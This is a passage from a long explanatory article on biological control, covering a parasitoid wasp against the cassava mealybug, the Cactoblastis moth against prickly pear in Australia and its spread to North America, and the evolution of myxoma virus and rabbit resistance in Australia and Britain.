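| More maize grown locally | 8.0 | 170 |
| Imported maize, such as food aid | 14.0 | 297 |

Norgaard chose cautious assumptions. He extrapolated a yield gain of 2.5 tonnes per hectare from Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire to the continent. He assumed that without the wasp, the mealybug would destroy at most 20% of the crop, and that this loss would shrink to zero over 25 years as farmers adopted resistant varieties and better methods. He also assumed that the wasp would prevent at most 60% of the loss, and that its contribution would also fall to zero.

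Zeddies and colleagues covered 27 countries over 40 years. They assumed that losses started at 80%, fell within five years to 40% in savannahs and highlands and 20% in rainforest, and then stayed there. In the savannah, the wasp eventually prevented 37 of those 40 percentage points of loss, and continued to until 2013. They also discounted future benefits at 6% a year rather than Norgaard's 10%, which gives distant harvests more weight.

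These choices raised the benefits, but the later study also counted more costs, which is partly why the two ratios are fairly close. Its costs came to $47 million, including the donors' overheads, compared with Norgaard's $14.8 million. When Zeddies and colleagues ran their calculation only to 2000, the ratio for locally grown cassava fell from 199 to 145, almost the same as Norgaard's.

The study's most doubtful assumption is that losses would have stayed at 20 to 40% for decades without the wasp. Zeddies and colleagues assumed the wasp's effect would not fade because they knew of no place where it had stopped controlling the mealybug. That is a good reason to expect the wasp to keep working, but it is little evidence of what plant breeders and farmers might have achieved without it. The study also held prices constant, though recovering harvests across a continent would normally lower them.

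Cassava often sells within Africa for far more than the world price of $90 a dry tonne used in the main calculation. At $167 a tonne, the benefit-cost ratio for locally grown cassava was 371, and at $333 it was 738. If the wasp prevented only half of the loss, the ratio at the world price was still 111. The ratio is very uncertain, but the programme would still be an excellent investment even if these estimates were several times too high.

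### Thailand and its neighbours

The mealybug turned up in Thailand in 2008 and soon spread to neighbouring countries and Indonesia, as *The Cassava Mealybug (Phenacoccus manihoti) in Asia* (2012) records. Losses reached 40% in parts of Thailand. This time the right wasp was already known, and Thailand released it in 2009.

*Continental-scale suppression of an invasive pest by a host-specific parasitoid* (2018) combines surveys, population studies and field experiments. It credits the wasp with restoring yields by up to 10 tonnes per hectare, worth several hundred dollars per hectare to farmers. It also links the mealybug's arrival to two- to threefold rises in agricultural commodity prices.

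*Biological control of an agricultural pest protects tropical forests* (2019) extends the argument to land use. When the mealybug reduced Thailand's harvest and prices rose, farmers in neighbouring countries had an incentive to clear forest for cassava. That incentive weakened once the wasp restored Thai yields. For the study, researchers surveyed 549 fields in mainland Southeast Asia between 2014 and 2017 and found the mealybug in 37% of them. The wasp was in almost 97% of the infested fields that they checked for it. Average parasitism ranged from 11% in one Vietnamese province to 67% in another.

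Where the wasp was present, fields with more parasitism had fewer mealybugs. This correlation is weaker evidence than the African experiments. The surveys began five years after the release, and the wasp avoids crowded tips, which could produce the same pattern even if it had little effect on mealybug numbers. Farmers in Asia also use insecticides against the mealybug, according to *Modelling cassava production and pest management under biotic and abiotic constraints* (2021), so some of the recovery may be due to spraying.

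The claim about forests is the least certain because it assumes that the wasp raised yields, that higher yields lowered prices and that lower prices reduced clearing. Roads, land policy and the prices of other crops also affect how much forest people clear. Higher yields can also encourage clearing by making cassava more profitable. The wasp may well have relieved some pressure on forests, but the timing of the changes cannot show how much.

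Zeddies and colleagues had warned that the mealybug might reach India, and described the wasp as a technology ready to use if it did. The mealybug arrived there in 2020. *Role of Biological Control in Management of Invasive Exotic Arthropod Pests* (2026) reports that India imported the wasp from Benin in 2021, released it the next year and brought the pest under control. Africa had waited about a decade for the same wasp, mostly because nobody knew where to look for it.

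## The Cactoblastis moth: prickly pear in Australia, then native cacti in North America

The cactus moth (*Cactoblastis cactorum*) comes from Argentina and neighbouring countries, and its caterpillars eat prickly pears, the cacti of the genus *Opuntia*. Entomologists brought it to Australia in 1925, and within ten years it had destroyed most of the prickly pear that had overrun Queensland and northern New South Wales. Australia has no native cacti, so a moth that eats only cacti posed little risk there. In 1957 people released it in the Caribbean, where prickly pears are native, and it later reached Florida, Texas and two Mexican islands.

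### Sixty million acres of cactus

The First Fleet brought prickly pear to Sydney in 1788 to feed cochineal insects, which produce a red dye. Those plants spread little beyond the east coast, according to the Hindustan Times' *In 1788, prickly pear from the Americas was brought to Australia*. The serious pests were two later arrivals from the southern coast of the United States, *Opuntia inermis* and *Opuntia stricta*, which recent papers usually treat as one species, *O. stricta*. Settlers planted them as hedges around their homesteads in the mid-1800s, so the invasion began in many places at once.

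Alan Dodd, the entomologist who led the campaign against the cactus, told its history to a Queensland audience in 1941. In *The Conquest of Prickly Pear*, he estimated that it infested about 10 million acres in 1900 and at least 60 million (24 million hectares) at its peak in 1925 or 1926, which means the area doubled about every ten years. Half of the area was dense cactus, and main roads ran for miles between walls of it up to six feet high. Hundreds of settlers left their land.

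Walton's *The history and current situation with Cactoblastis cactorum in Australia* gives the area covered by prickly pear as 22 million acres in 1919, more than all of Australia's crops covered, and 60 million in 1924. It seems unlikely that the area nearly tripled in five years, so the earlier survey probably missed a lot of scattered cactus.

A prickly pear consists of flat, fleshy stem segments called pads, and a new plant can grow from a broken pad or root. Ploughing and chopping therefore spread the cactus, as *Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia* points out. Dodd objected to machinery and poison mainly because they cost far more than the grazing land they would have saved was worth. Researchers at Dulacca in Queensland ran tens of thousands of experiments on chemical, physical and biological control between 1912 and 1917. Queensland also offered a £5,000 reward for an effective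 method in 1901 and doubled it in 1907, but nobody ever claimed it. Some of the suggestions, listed in Google Arts & Culture's *The Prickly Pear Prize*, were steamrollers, arsenic and a machine that would burn the cactus with mirrors.

### The search for an insect

By then, a cochineal insect had already destroyed most stands of another species, drooping prickly pear, in northern Queensland within three years of its release, according to the Queensland Government's *The prickly pear story*. The insect did not control the common species, and the First World War interrupted the research. In 1920 the governments of Australia, Queensland and New South Wales set up the Commonwealth Prickly Pear Board to try again.

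Over the next 17 years, the Board's entomologists found about 150 insects in the Americas that fed only on cacti. They sent about 50 of them to Australia, where 12 became established. Before releasing an insect, they confined it with many kinds of economically valuable plants and rejected it if it could breed on anything except prickly pear. UC Riverside describes this as the first biological control project to test host plants on a large scale. The entomologists also removed the insects' own parasitoids and predators so that these would not limit the insects in Australia.

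These tests showed whether the insects would eat crops, which was what mattered to Australian farmers. Nobody there had reason to worry about how many kinds of prickly pear an insect would eat. *Challenges Inherent in Controlling Prickly Pear Species* notes that the cactus moth eats more kinds than cochineal insects do. This broad diet was useful in Australia because the moth comes from South America and had never encountered the North American species it was supposed to control.

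### From 2,750 eggs to three billion

Two attempts to breed the moth failed in the early 1920s. Then a single shipment of 2,750 eggs arrived from Argentina in early 1925. Moths raised from them in cages laid 100,000 eggs in September and October, and the next generation laid 2.54 million the following February and March. The population had grown about 36-fold in one generation and 25-fold in the next.

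The Board made its first trial releases in early 1926 and had put out 9 million eggs by the end of 1927. By then, workers could collect all the eggs they needed in the field. Between 1928 and 1930 they distributed about 3 billion, giving them free to landowners and placing them along roads from lorries. UC Riverside gives a total of 2.7 billion.

Dodd's figures for one site show roughly how fast the moth multiplied in the wild. The Board released 100,000 eggs there in February 1926, and workers gathered 300 million eggs in February 1930. The moth has two generations a year in Australia, so it had multiplied 3,000-fold in eight generations, or about 2.7-fold in each. The true rate was probably higher because the workers would not have found every egg.

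### Collapse, regrowth and a second collapse

In August 1930 prickly pear grew almost unbroken for 150 miles along the Moonie River. The moth was still rare there and had done no damage. When Dodd returned two years later, 90% of the cactus had collapsed into rotting pulp. The moth destroyed the last large area of original cactus in Queensland in 1933.

The moth destroyed the cactus so quickly that it ran out of food, and caterpillars starved in enormous numbers. Meanwhile, the cactus grew back from stumps that had not rotted, and the infestation soon looked as bad as before. The surviving moths multiplied once they had enough to eat and brought the regrowth under control by 1935, so the Board did not need to release more. Later waves of regrowth were much smaller.

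Estimates of how much cactus the moth destroyed vary by place and date. The National Museum of Australia reports that by 1933 the moth had cleared about 80% of the infested land in Queensland and 50 to 60% in New South Wales. In 1941 Dodd thought more than 95% of the cactus in Queensland was gone. He doubted that the remaining patches of fairly dense growth covered more than 100,000 acres, whereas dense cactus had covered 25 million acres 14 years earlier.

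Dodd described no comparison with areas the moth could not reach. But the cactus collapsed in one district after another as the moth built up, and the regrowth collapsed when the moth recovered. Drought or disease alone could not easily explain both. It is less clear how much the other insects contributed. Before the moth caused much damage, cochineal insects, a plant-sucking bug and a spider mite were already thinning dense cactus and killing seedlings, and Dodd thought they would have justified the programme by themselves. The University of Texas at Austin (2025) also credits mass-released cochineal insects with making the moth more effective by attacking other parts of the plant.

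The economic benefits were large, though the moth was not the only cause. By 1941 settlers had taken up 22 million acres that dense cactus had made almost worthless. Dodd valued this land at £10 million or more. Butter production at Chinchilla rose from 400,000 pounds in 1926 to 3.1 million in 1939, and he attributed the whole increase to the disappearance of the cactus. But he also wrote that settlers had to fell trees, dig dams and build fences and roads before they could use the land.

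### How the caterpillars kill a cactus

A female moth lays 100 to 300 eggs, in sticks of about 75 that look like cactus spines. The caterpillars hatch together and break through the tough skin of a pad as a group. They hollow out the pad until only the skin and fibres remain, then move to the next. Soft-rot bacteria enter through the wounds and help kill the plant. Older plants with woody pads often suffer less because the caterpillars struggle to get in.

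In 1941 most districts of Queensland had only scattered cacti, and the moth survived wherever they grew. A common explanation is that both species stay scarce because each keeps dying out locally and returning. When a moth finds a clump of cactus, its descendants can destroy the clump and then starve. New plants grow elsewhere from seeds or fragments until another moth finds them. Dodd recorded females travelling 24 kilometres to lay eggs, so moths are likely to find any clump eventually.

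The way the moth lays its eggs may also keep it from killing every plant at once. A female lays no more than about four egg sticks, so her larvae crowd onto a few plants and can leave others nearby untouched.

The starvation and regrowth of the early 1930s fit this explanation, but they happened across whole districts, so they don't show what happens in small patches. Testing that would require years of records of how often the cactus and the moth disappeared from individual patches and came back.

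### From Nevis to Florida

Other countries soon wanted the moth. South Africa introduced it in 1933 with less success, possibly because predators killed more of the caterpillars and some cacti suited them less well. The moth failed to establish in Kenya. *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions* reports no recorded harm to other plants from any insect released against cacti outside the Americas.

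*Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* explains that the moth was introduced to Nevis, an island in the eastern Caribbean, in 1957 to help cattle owners by reducing both native and introduced prickly pears. Better host-range tests would not have prevented the harm to native cacti on Nevis, because the release was intended to reduce them. But a flying insect is hard to contain on a Caribbean island, so the release also exposed cacti in every country the moth could reach from there.

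People later released the moth on other islands, including Antigua, Montserrat and the Caymans. By the 1980s it had also reached Cuba, Hispaniola, Puerto Rico and the Bahamas, probably by wind, though people may have carried it. Entomologists found it in the Florida Keys in 1989. It could have arrived on the wind, in a shipment of ornamental cacti or in a passenger's luggage.

The moth spread from Florida north to the Carolinas and west along the Gulf coast, reaching Louisiana in 2009 and Texas in 2017. The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) restricted the movement of prickly pears out of infested states. APHIS's *South American Cactus Moth; Territorial and Import Regulations* (2011) also describes a programme, partly funded by Mexico, to release sterile moths along the Gulf coast. Wild moths that mate with sterile ones leave few or no surviving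 young.

Mexico had good reason to pay for work in another country. It produces 74% of the world's food from prickly pears, according to *Ecological Niche Modeling to Calculate Ideal Sites to Introduce a Natural Enemy*, and wild prickly pears cover more than 3 million hectares of Mexico and the south-western United States.

The moth turned up on Isla Mujeres in July 2006 and on nearby Isla Contoy in May 2007. Mexican authorities eradicated both populations by setting traps baited with the moth's sex pheromone, removing infested plants and releasing sterile males. Finding the moth early and on small islands helped. Similar methods have not stopped it on the US mainland.

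The Hindustan Times reports that the moth has begun destroying Mexico's commercial crop. This is probably a mistake, because *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* describes Mexico as free of the moth after the two eradications.

### Harm to native cacti

In the south-eastern United States, the moth attacks two widespread native prickly pears, *O. stricta* and *O. humifusa*. Field studies published between 2009 and 2017 found that after the moth arrived, more plants of both species died, and the plants became smaller and reproduced less. Florida now lists *O. stricta*, the species that overran Australia, as threatened.

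It is harder to work out how much of this damage the moth caused. A native moth, a bug and a scale insect feed on the same two cacti, and *The influence of herbivory and weather on the vital rates* considers weather as another possible cause. There is good evidence that the moth harms local stands, but local losses do not show that a whole species is heading for extinction.

In Texas the moth also feeds on *O. engelmannii*, a large prickly pear that shelters quail and other wildlife. The University of Texas at Austin reports that the caterpillars can kill big plants or break them into many small ones, which give poor cover and are a nuisance to landowners.

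### The moth in Texas

APHIS removed prickly pears from infested parts of four Texas counties in 2018, but that November researchers found the moth farther south-west. Between 2017 and 2020 it advanced about 46 kilometres a year. At that speed it would have needed about seven years to reach the Mexican border. Females in a laboratory flight test covered only 2.2 kilometres on average, so wind or people probably carried some of the moths that founded new populations.

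The advance then slowed to an average of 7.5 kilometres a year between 2020 and 2023. Severe winter storms killed both moths and cacti, and drought may have contributed. The moth had also reached areas with many native cactus moths, whose parasitoids may have begun attacking it. The only evidence for this so far is that native moths are common where the advance slowed.

The slowdown may not last. The moth occupied about 6.7 million acres of Texas in December 2023 and 7.3 million a year later, an increase of roughly 9%.

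### A wasp from Argentina against the moth

Researchers now want to control the moth with another introduced enemy, *Apanteles opuntiarum*, a parasitoid wasp from Argentina. Its larvae develop together inside a caterpillar, which keeps feeding for a time. The proposal is based on enemy release, since the moth reached North America without its Argentine parasitoids.

The wasp *Apanteles opuntiarum* looked like a poor candidate at first because entomologists confused it with a relative, *Apanteles alexanderi*, which attacks several kinds of cactus moth and could have permanently suppressed the native moths if released in North America. In 2012 taxonomists used DNA and physical features to separate the two species. Field surveys in Argentina then found *A. opuntiarum* only in the cactus moth and one close relative, *Cactoblastis doddi*.

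Researchers exported the wasp to a quarantine laboratory in Gainesville, Florida, in 2013. They collected native cactus moths from the south-eastern and south-western states, reared them and exposed them to female wasps in the laboratory. The results supported the field evidence of a narrow host range, but much of this testing remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many native species the researchers tested or under what conditions. Even so, the tests addressed the right question for North America, where any harm from the wasp would most likely fall on the moth's native relatives.

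Florida's agriculture department asked APHIS in 2023 to approve the release. The University of Texas at Austin expected the first releases in 2025, but APHIS had not approved them by October 2026. APHIS's *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents* invites comments on the petition until 10 October 2026.

If APHIS approves the wasp, it may reduce the moth's numbers without stopping its spread. In Argentina, parasitic wasps and flies together cause about 20% of the moth's deaths. At Dodd's release site, the moth population grew 2.7-fold in each generation. A population growing that fast would still more than double if the wasp killed 20% of the caterpillars, and the wasp would have to kill about 63% to stop the growth. Growth is probably slower in Texas, where the cactus is less continuous and native parasitoids may already attack the moth,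 so a lower kill rate could be enough. The wasp may also do better in Texas than in Argentina if it leaves its own enemies behind.

Climate could limit the wasp's usefulness. *Ecological Niche Modeling to Calculate Ideal Sites to Introduce a Natural Enemy* predicts that the moth could live as far west as Baja California and throughout the cactus-growing regions of north-central Mexico, but that much less of this area would suit the wasp. The wasp may be most useful in Texas, where its predicted range overlaps with places where researchers have trapped the moth.

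## Myxoma virus and rabbits: how the virus and its host evolved after 1950

Myxoma virus is a poxvirus of the tapeti, a South American forest rabbit in which it usually causes only a harmless lump on the skin. In the European rabbit (*Oryctolagus cuniculus*) it causes myxomatosis, which killed almost every infected rabbit when Australian scientists released the virus in 1950. Like the cactus moth, the virus was a new association with its target. Both virus and rabbit then evolved. Within two years, slightly milder strains were replacing the original, and within a decade far more wild rabbits were surviving infection. Researchers could measure both changes because they had kept the original virus and could compare wild rabbits with laboratory rabbits of the same species that had no history of the disease.

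### The rabbit problem

Domestic rabbits reached Australia with the first settlers in 1788 but spread only locally. The invasion began in 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen wild rabbits to hunt on his estate near Geelong, in Victoria. Infobae's *El día que la nostalgia por la cacería convirtió a los conejos* (2026) explains that wild rabbits survived much better in the bush than domestic ones. Within 50 years they had spread across two-thirds of the continent. A female can have up to 50 young a year, and the young start breeding at four months.

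Rabbits stripped pastures, dug up the ground and drove many farmers off their land. Western Australia began building enormous fences in 1901, but the rabbits got past them. Traps, poison and shooting also failed. Even a few rabbits can stop native trees and shrubs from growing back. *Primary producers and threatened species get big lift from rabbit biocontrol* (2022) reports damage to mulga, a tree of the dry interior, from as few as one rabbit per 100 hectares.

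Nobody knows how many rabbits there were. Infobae gives an estimate of 10 billion for 1920. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) puts the number before 1950 in the hundreds of millions, and possibly ten times higher.

### The release of 1950

Scientists had suggested myxomatosis as a way to control rabbits as early as 1918. In the 1930s they tested how deadly the virus was and whether it infected other species, then released it in very dry country, where it failed to spread. The sites had no mosquitoes, its main carriers in Australia. A mosquito picks up the virus on its mouthparts when it probes infected skin, then carries it to the next rabbit it bites. The virus does not multiply inside the mosquito.

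Between March and November 1950, researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley, in south-eastern Australia. Again the virus spread poorly and seemed to die out. In December it reappeared and swept across the south-east. Floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in normally dry areas, and rabbits were abundant and had no immunity. Landowners probably helped the virus spread by moving sick rabbits. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports that the disease spread 2,000 kilometres in three months.

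The released strain came from a rabbit infected in Brazil around 1910, and laboratories had maintained it in rabbits for 40 years. It killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. The fall in total rabbit numbers is much less certain. Fenner, Marshall and Woodroofe explained in *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits* that it was hard to establish how many rabbits an area had held before the disease arrived. Some local populations fell by 99 to 100%. Researchers who drove for days through formerly infested country saw only occasional survivors. They guessed that tens of millions of rabbits had died, but warned that they had little basis for the figure.

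The first epidemic ended in the southern autumn of 1951, when cooler weather reduced mosquito activity and few susceptible rabbits remained. The disease returned in September 1951, and this time people also inoculated rabbits in large campaigns to spread it.

A second, unplanned experiment began in Europe in June 1952, when a landowner at Maillebois in France infected two wild rabbits with another Brazilian strain of the virus. The disease spread across western Europe and reached Britain in 1953. Rabbit numbers fell by an estimated 99% in Britain and 90 to 95% in France, despite strenuous efforts to stop the disease.

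### Fenner's five grades of virulence

The Australian virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues developed a scale for comparing viruses from the field. They gave a low dose of each virus to a small group of laboratory rabbits, usually five or six, and recorded how many died and how long they lived. Survival time was the more useful measure because six rabbits are too few to distinguish a virus that kills 99% from one that kills 95%, but enough to show whether death usually comes on day 11 or day 16.

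Fenner's team used five grades and later divided the third into IIIA and IIIB. The table gives each grade's criteria and its share of field samples from Britain, as measured in *Changes in the virulence of myxoma virus strains in Britain*.

| Grade | Infected laboratory rabbits that die | Average survival (days) | Britain, 1962 | Britain, 1975 | Britain, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Over 99% | 13 or less | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
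| II | 95–99% | 14–16 | 17.6% | 25.8% | 35.8% |
| IIIA | 90–95% | 17–22 | 38.8% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| IIIB | 70–90% | 23–28 | 24.8% | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| IV | 50–70% | 29–50 | 14.0% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| V | Under 50% | Not set | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0% |

In Australia, researchers tested only two viruses from the first epidemic, and both were grade I. By the autumn of 1952, only two of the six viruses tested were grade I. Grade III then predominated for about 30 years, with smaller numbers of grade IV. When researchers found a highly virulent virus, people had usually released the original strain nearby shortly before.

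The virus became milder after 1950, but the typical field strain still killed most of the laboratory rabbits it infected. In Britain, virulence rose after 1962, as the share of grade II strains doubled and grade IV strains almost disappeared.

### The trade-off between virulence and transmission

A virus that kills quickly has less time to spread. Mosquitoes pass on myxoma virus efficiently only while the rabbit's skin contains a high level of it. The original strain reached that level fast but killed the rabbit in about 10 to 12 days. In mosquito experiments on laboratory rabbits, grade IV viruses spread best because they stayed above the necessary level for a long time. A grade V virus spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled it.

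Epidemiologists describe spread with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of animals that one infected animal would infect in a population with no immunity. An infection can spread only if R0 is greater than 1. In a simple model:

R0 = βN/(μ + α + γ)

Here N is the density of hosts and β is the transmission rate, or how readily the infection passes between animals. An infected rabbit dies of the virus at a daily rate α, dies of other causes at rate μ, and recovers at rate γ. The top of the fraction, βN, is the number of new infections that one sick rabbit causes per day. Dividing 1 by the bottom gives the average number of days it stays infectious.

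Suppose a sick rabbit infects 0.3 others a day whichever strain it carries, and μ is 0.005. The other values in this example are also invented, but they roughly match grades I, IIIB and V.

| Strain | α | γ | Days infectious | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.095 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 0.030 | 0.005 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Mild | 0.015 | 0.080 | 10 | 3 |

For the intermediate strain, R0 is 0.3 ÷ (0.005 + 0.030 + 0.005) = 7.5. Infections with the severe and mild strains both last an average of 10 days, the severe ones because the rabbit dies and the mild ones mostly because it recovers. Infections with the intermediate strain last an average of 25 days. Since a rabbit that recovers from one strain is immune to the others, the strains compete for the same hosts, and in this model the one with the highest R0 eventually replaces the others.

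The advantage matters more after a population crash. If rabbit density fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the R0 values would be 0.6, 1.5 and 0.6, and only the intermediate strain could persist. This assumes that transmission falls in proportion to rabbit numbers, which may not hold when mosquitoes carry the virus. The example also assumes the same β for every strain, although a strain that produces less virus in the skin would infect fewer mosquitoes.

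In myxomatosis, virulence affects both transmission and how long a host stays infectious, so the virus need not evolve towards harmlessness. People once expected parasites to evolve that way, but as Kerr and colleagues explain, the theorists Robert May and Roy Anderson pointed out in 1983 that this would follow only if virulence had no effect on either.

In experiments with fleas, the main carriers in Britain, intermediate strains also spread best, but they were slightly more virulent ones. The best sources of infection were wild rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died, and these had grade IIIA viruses. Rabbits that survived were poor sources, whichever virus they had. Later work found that fleas moved freely between live rabbits. Researchers had first thought that virulent strains did well in Britain because fleas left a rabbit only when it died.

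Intermediate strains also took over where there were too few mosquitoes for widespread outbreaks. *Myxomatosis on the Western Plains of Victoria* describes one such area, where sick rabbits were present all winter and every field strain had evolved to intermediate virulence. The trade-off therefore seems to hold for several ways of spreading the virus, though the most successful grade of virulence can vary.

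Australian field samples were mostly grade III even though grade IV spread best in the laboratory, probably because wild rabbits were becoming resistant. A virus that lasts for weeks in an ordinary rabbit may not last as long in a resistant one, so a more virulent strain, such as grade III, then has the advantage. Models of the disease predict that grade IV spreads best in populations without resistance and grade IIIB in more resistant ones.

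### How wild rabbits became resistant

To measure resistance, researchers gave a standard strain of the virus to wild rabbits that had never had the disease and compared the results from year to year. The strain was KM13, a grade III virus from December 1952. Among rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales, it killed 90% at first but only 26% after seven annual epidemics, or about seven generations.

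The sampling was imperfect. According to a later part of the same series, *Studies in the epidemiology of infectious myxomatosis of rabbits*, staff in 1953 usually dug rabbits out of their warrens, so some of the animals were siblings. At Lake Urana in 1954 and 1955, they sampled a wider area by catching rabbits at night with nets and a spotlight. A few related animals could distort one year's result, but they are unlikely to explain such a large fall over seven years.

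Milder strains of the virus probably helped resistance spread. A strain that kills 99.8% of infected rabbits leaves almost no survivors to breed, so most of the next generation may descend from animals that escaped infection by luck. A strain that kills 90% leaves more survivors, and rabbits with some inherited resistance are more likely to survive it. Hot summers may have sped up the spread of resistance because heat greatly improves a rabbit's chance of surviving a milder strain.

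Resistant rabbits still catch the disease, but they seem to control the virus better early on, before it has spread through the body. This gives the rest of the immune system time to clear it. The illness is much like one caused by a less virulent strain, though a sufficiently virulent strain can still kill them.

Resistance varied from place to place. Parer, Sobey and colleagues (1994) bred wild rabbits from six places in Australia and one in New Zealand and infected 1,392 of their offspring with seven strains. Rabbits from inland Australia were the most resistant. The team also found that survival time did not predict how many of these rabbits a strain would kill. Fenner's grades depend heavily on survival time, so Parer and colleagues suggested that field strains may have been more virulent than their published grades indicate.

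In Australia, rabbits' resistance to the virus rose quickly in the 1950s and then changed little. It rose again after people introduced European rabbit fleas as an additional carrier in the late 1960s. British rabbits became resistant more slowly. In 1966, rabbits from one site survived a grade III virus only slightly better than laboratory rabbits did, but by 1976 nearly 80% of rabbits from that site survived it. This increase in resistance may be why more virulent strains became more common in Britain over the same period.

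### The same genetic changes in three countries

In 2019, Alves and others looked for the genes behind this resistance by comparing modern rabbits from Australia, Britain and France with museum specimens from before the epidemics. They found parallel changes in all three countries, many involving genes of the innate immune system, the body's first defence against infection. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022), Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues say that how these genes protect rabbits is still largely unknown.

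Australia's wild rabbits came from Britain, and Britain's came from mainland Europe, so most of the useful gene variants were probably present in all three populations at low frequency before the virus arrived. That would help explain why resistance appeared so quickly, since seven generations is very little time for new mutations to arise and spread. Miguel Carneiro, one of the researchers, told MRCVSonline that the changes might also protect rabbits against other viruses.

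The virus evolved less predictably. Australian and British strains came to cause similar diseases but share almost no mutations. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* compared nine Australian viruses and found 109 changes that altered a protein and 18 insertions or deletions. Because so many genes affect the disease, different combinations of mutations can make it similarly severe.

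### Virulence rises again

Myxoma virus did not always evolve to be less virulent, although the best-known account of myxomatosis ends with a milder virus and more resistant rabbits. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* describes a strain from February 1951, called Glenfield, that was more virulent in resistant rabbits than the virus people had released.

Viruses from the 1990s showed a clearer change. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues tested them on laboratory rabbits in *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017). Most caused little of the skin swelling typical of myxomatosis. Instead, the rabbits' immune systems collapsed, bacteria spread through their organs and the rabbits died suddenly. Some of these viruses killed faster than the original virus. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports similar acute deaths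 from British viruses, which had evolved separately.

For the 2022 study, Kerr and colleagues tested viruses collected in Australia between 2012 and 2015. Of the 173 rabbits infected with Australian viruses, 100 died in this sudden way. The most virulent strain killed all six fully susceptible rabbits in one trial, after an average of 9.1 days. The mildest killed five of six susceptible rabbits in the same trial but none of six from a partly resistant laboratory line.

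The team thinks the virus evolved to suppress inflammation in the skin, which would let it multiply there for longer and reach more mosquitoes and fleas. This might only prolong the infection in a resistant wild rabbit, but it could leave a laboratory rabbit defenceless against its own bacteria. The idea fits the symptoms, but nobody has identified the mutations responsible.

These deaths also make the old grades hard to apply. In earlier tests, antibacterial drugs lengthened the average survival of rabbits infected with one of the modern viruses from 11.7 to 16.1 days but did not help those infected with the original strain. A grade I result may now depend partly on which bacteria a rabbit carries. Chance also has a large effect in groups of six rabbits. One virus from Canberra scored IIIA in one trial and I in another, although both trials used rabbits from the same line.

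Penn State's *Rabbit virus has evolved to become more deadly, new research finds* quotes Andrew Read, who worked on the study, as saying that viruses do not always become milder. The evidence supports him, but the headline is true only of laboratory rabbits, which lack the resistance that wild rabbits evolved. When researchers gave viruses from the 1990s to wild rabbits of the same period, about half or fewer died. Those rabbits were still far more likely to survive the virus than their ancestors had been in 1950.

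### Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus

As myxomatosis lost some of its effect, Australia turned to a second virus. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (RHDV), a calicivirus first identified in domestic rabbits in China in 1984, destroys the liver and kills most adult rabbits it infects. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, was testing it on Wardang Island in South Australia when the virus escaped to the mainland in October 1995. It became established across the country within a year.

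*Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports that rabbit numbers initially fell by more than 90%. In later monitoring, the average reduction was 67% in drier areas and 28% in wetter ones. Infection with a related, harmless virus already circulating among Australian rabbits may have protected some of them.

The timing of a release also matters. Rabbits under about 10 weeks old usually survive the 1995 virus and are then immune for life, so a release during the breeding season can immunise young rabbits instead of killing them. Farmonline's *Rabbit biocontrol funding missing from budget* cites University of New South Wales research which found that 74% of releases happened at the wrong time.

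Two more strains then appeared in Australia without an official release. The first arrived in 2014. The second, and more important, was RHDV2, which had emerged in France in 2010. In May 2015, before the planned release of another strain, researchers near Canberra checked three dead wild rabbits and found RHDV2 in one of them. Hall, Mahar and colleagues (2015) noted in *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* that RHDV2 could partly overcome immunity to older strains.

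RHDV2 can also kill very young rabbits, so it can start spreading earlier in the breeding season. These two advantages probably explain why it largely displaced the 1995 virus. *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* found that RHDV2 was still holding rabbit numbers down eight years after its discovery in Australia. RHDV2 also infects hares and cottontails, so its host range is wider than the 1995 virus's.

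Communities released K5, a Korean strain of RHDV, at 323 sites in March 2017, as planned. Farmonline's *Rabbit virus program wins top biosecurity award* reports that rabbit numbers fell by an average of 34% after one month. That figure compares counts before and after the release, and RHDV2 was already spreading, so K5 may not have caused all of the decline. But many rabbits may already have been immune, which would have limited K5's effect, whereas myxoma virus spread among rabbits with no immunity in 1950.

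### How far rabbits remain below their former numbers

The best evidence of lasting control comes from the early 1990s, after 40 years of evolution and before RHDV arrived. Rabbit numbers were then at perhaps 5% of their former level in farming areas and 25% in the rangelands, the dry grazing country of the interior. These estimates are rough because the former level is uncertain. The virus was also not the only control, since farmers had been poisoning rabbits and destroying warrens. Still, numbers were far below those before 1950, even though most resistant rabbits could by then survive the strain that started the first epidemic.

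RHDV, the second virus, cut rabbit numbers by an average of 67% in drier areas. A cut of that size in the rangelands would have reduced rabbits from 25% to about 8% of their former level. In wetter farming areas, a 28% cut would have reduced them from 5% to less than 4%. Rabbits have since partly recovered in some places, so these figures suggest the most that RHDV added to the control of rabbits.

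A current estimate of the national rabbit population is 200 million. That would be 2% of the 10 billion reported for 1920, but it could be a large share of the 1950 population if the lowest estimates for that year are right. The regional figures from the 1990s are more useful than either comparison.

Farmonline reported in 2022 that Australia's rabbit viruses were only about a third as effective as they once were, citing the 99.8% death rate of 1950 and the 34% reduction from K5. These figures measure different things, because the first is the share of infected rabbits that died and the second is the fall in a whole population, including rabbits that never caught the virus. The Lake Urana tests are better evidence of declining effectiveness because they used the same strain each time, and they show a very large decline.

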